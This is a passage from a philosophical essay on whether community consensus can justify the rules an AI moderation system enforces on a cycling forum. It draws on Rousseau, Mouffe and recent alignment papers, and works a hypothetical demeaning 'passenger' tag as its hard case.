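Rousseau also advised that the more important a decision is, the closer the vote should be to unanimous, and the more urgent it is, the smaller the majority it should need. A forum could follow this by requiring broad support for changes to its rules while letting a bare majority of moderators temporarily hide a post that reveals someone's address.

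### Disagreement that lasts

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to making consensus the goal. In her view, every consensus reflects who had power and leaves somebody out. She thinks a healthy democracy keeps its conflicts in the open. Opponents can share a commitment to liberty and equality, disagree about what these require, and still accept each other's right to fight for their side. If a society hides such conflicts behind an apparent consensus, they may return in a more hostile form.

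The forum's dispute over blunt advice could be a conflict of this kind. Each side may keep the other from going too far, and newcomers can see that both views are acceptable. If an AI system enforces the winning side's view on every comment within seconds, readers will rarely see the comments the losing side wanted to defend. The dispute may seem over even though nobody has changed their mind.

Mouffe accepts that groups have to make decisions but regards these decisions as temporary and open to challenge. A consensus label is compatible with her view if it comes with a record of dissent and a review date. Her argument is a better objection to organisers who treat any remaining disagreement as a failure than to consensus labels themselves. It doesn't apply to disagreements caused by misreading, such as when someone overlooks the word "not", because there is little value in preserving them.

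### A fair discussion that produces a demeaning rule

The hardest case for the argument from agreement is one where the discussion was fair but some members still object to the result. Suppose some of the forum's members ride electric bikes because a disability prevents them from riding ordinary ones. Someone proposes that the AI system should tag their posts "passenger". Everyone has a chance to speak, nobody threatens anyone, and members vote in private. Nearly all members, including most of the disabled riders, support the tag as a harmless joke. Two disabled riders object that it marks them as people who don't really belong.

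A defender of the argument could say that the discussion must have been unfair, perhaps because the disabled riders who voted for the tag had become used to jokes at their expense. This is worth checking, but if the defender calls a discussion unfair whenever it reaches a bad result, "fair" just means "produced a good result", and the agreement adds nothing to the justification. If fairness depends only on how the discussion went, a fair discussion can produce a demeaning rule.

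Rousseau's theory doesn't clearly rule out the tag. He required laws to be general, but he allowed them to create classes of citizens as long as they didn't name individuals. On Gilbert's account, the members who agreed have the standing to complain if one of them stops using the tag, but she distinguishes having the standing to make a demand from being justified in making it. Habermas lets a community with shared values decide how it wants to live, but only within moral limits. On Valentini's account, the company that runs the system has no duty to apply the tag if the tag is morally impermissible. These moral limits can't come from the forum's own agreement, because they restrict what the forum may agree to.

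The best reason to reject the tag is that the people it describes lose standing in their own community. A neutral tag such as "e-bike" would be just as informative. The riders who find the joke funny can use the nickname for themselves, but they can't consent for the two who object or for a disabled rider who joins next year.

The company should therefore refuse to automate the tag. It should be careful about when it refuses, because developers also misjudge what is offensive, as they did when they trained models that flagged harmless posts in African American English. Disliking the forum's sense of humour isn't a good enough reason to refuse. The company can defend its refusal better if it explains whom the rule harms and how, and gives the forum a chance to respond.

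### Fitting a community and acting rightly

Whether a system fits a community's norms and whether it acts rightly are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible:

| | Acts rightly | Acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the forum's norms** | Keeps a comment that quotes an insult in order to criticise it | Tags disabled riders as "passengers" |
| **Departs from the forum's norms** | Refuses to add the tag | Removes the comment that quotes an insult |

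The forum's test labels should still record that its rule requires the tag. If the company changed those labels because it disapproved of the rule, a model that refused to apply the tag would get a high score, and people would wrongly conclude that it followed the forum's norms. It is more honest for the company to report that the model departs from the rule and explain why.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a similar distinction between people's preferences and the standard a system should meet. According to the paper, annotators who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge them by a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and their choices help a model learn an approximation of that standard. The paper adds that developers shouldn't confuse their formula for combining these choices with a definition of what is right. If most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, a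 model that learns from the majority's labels will probably cause harm, even if the developers count every label correctly.

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, likewise treats preferences as evidence for alignment but "not its final standard". Majority support wouldn't make a discriminatory policy just. Neuman also points out that people may accuse a model of failing to represent human values when it resists a common prejudice.

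*Positive Alignment* (2026) agrees that preferences are informative. It argues that the standards for an AI system should suit the system's social role and rest on fair deliberation among the people with a stake in it. But as the "passenger" tag shows, people can deliberate fairly and still agree on a bad standard.

How much an agreement can justify depends on what the members are agreeing about. If a forum's members agree to ban advertising, they have largely settled the matter, because they are entitled to decide what kind of forum they want. If they agree that a rule wrongs nobody, their agreement is only evidence that this is true, and the strength of that evidence depends on who agreed and why.

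Making it safe to object to a rule is fairer to the people who bear its costs, and it also makes their agreement stronger evidence that the rule is fair. Suppose a rule initially seems as likely to be fair as unfair. If shop owners who benefit from it would support it 90% of the time whether or not it is fair to others, their support is no evidence that it is fair. If a person who bears its costs would accept it 80% of the time if it is fair and 20% of the time if it isn't, that person's acceptance raises the probability that it is fair from 50% to 80%. But if pressure or low expectations would lead the same person to accept an unfair rule 60% of the time, their acceptance raises the probability only to about 57%.
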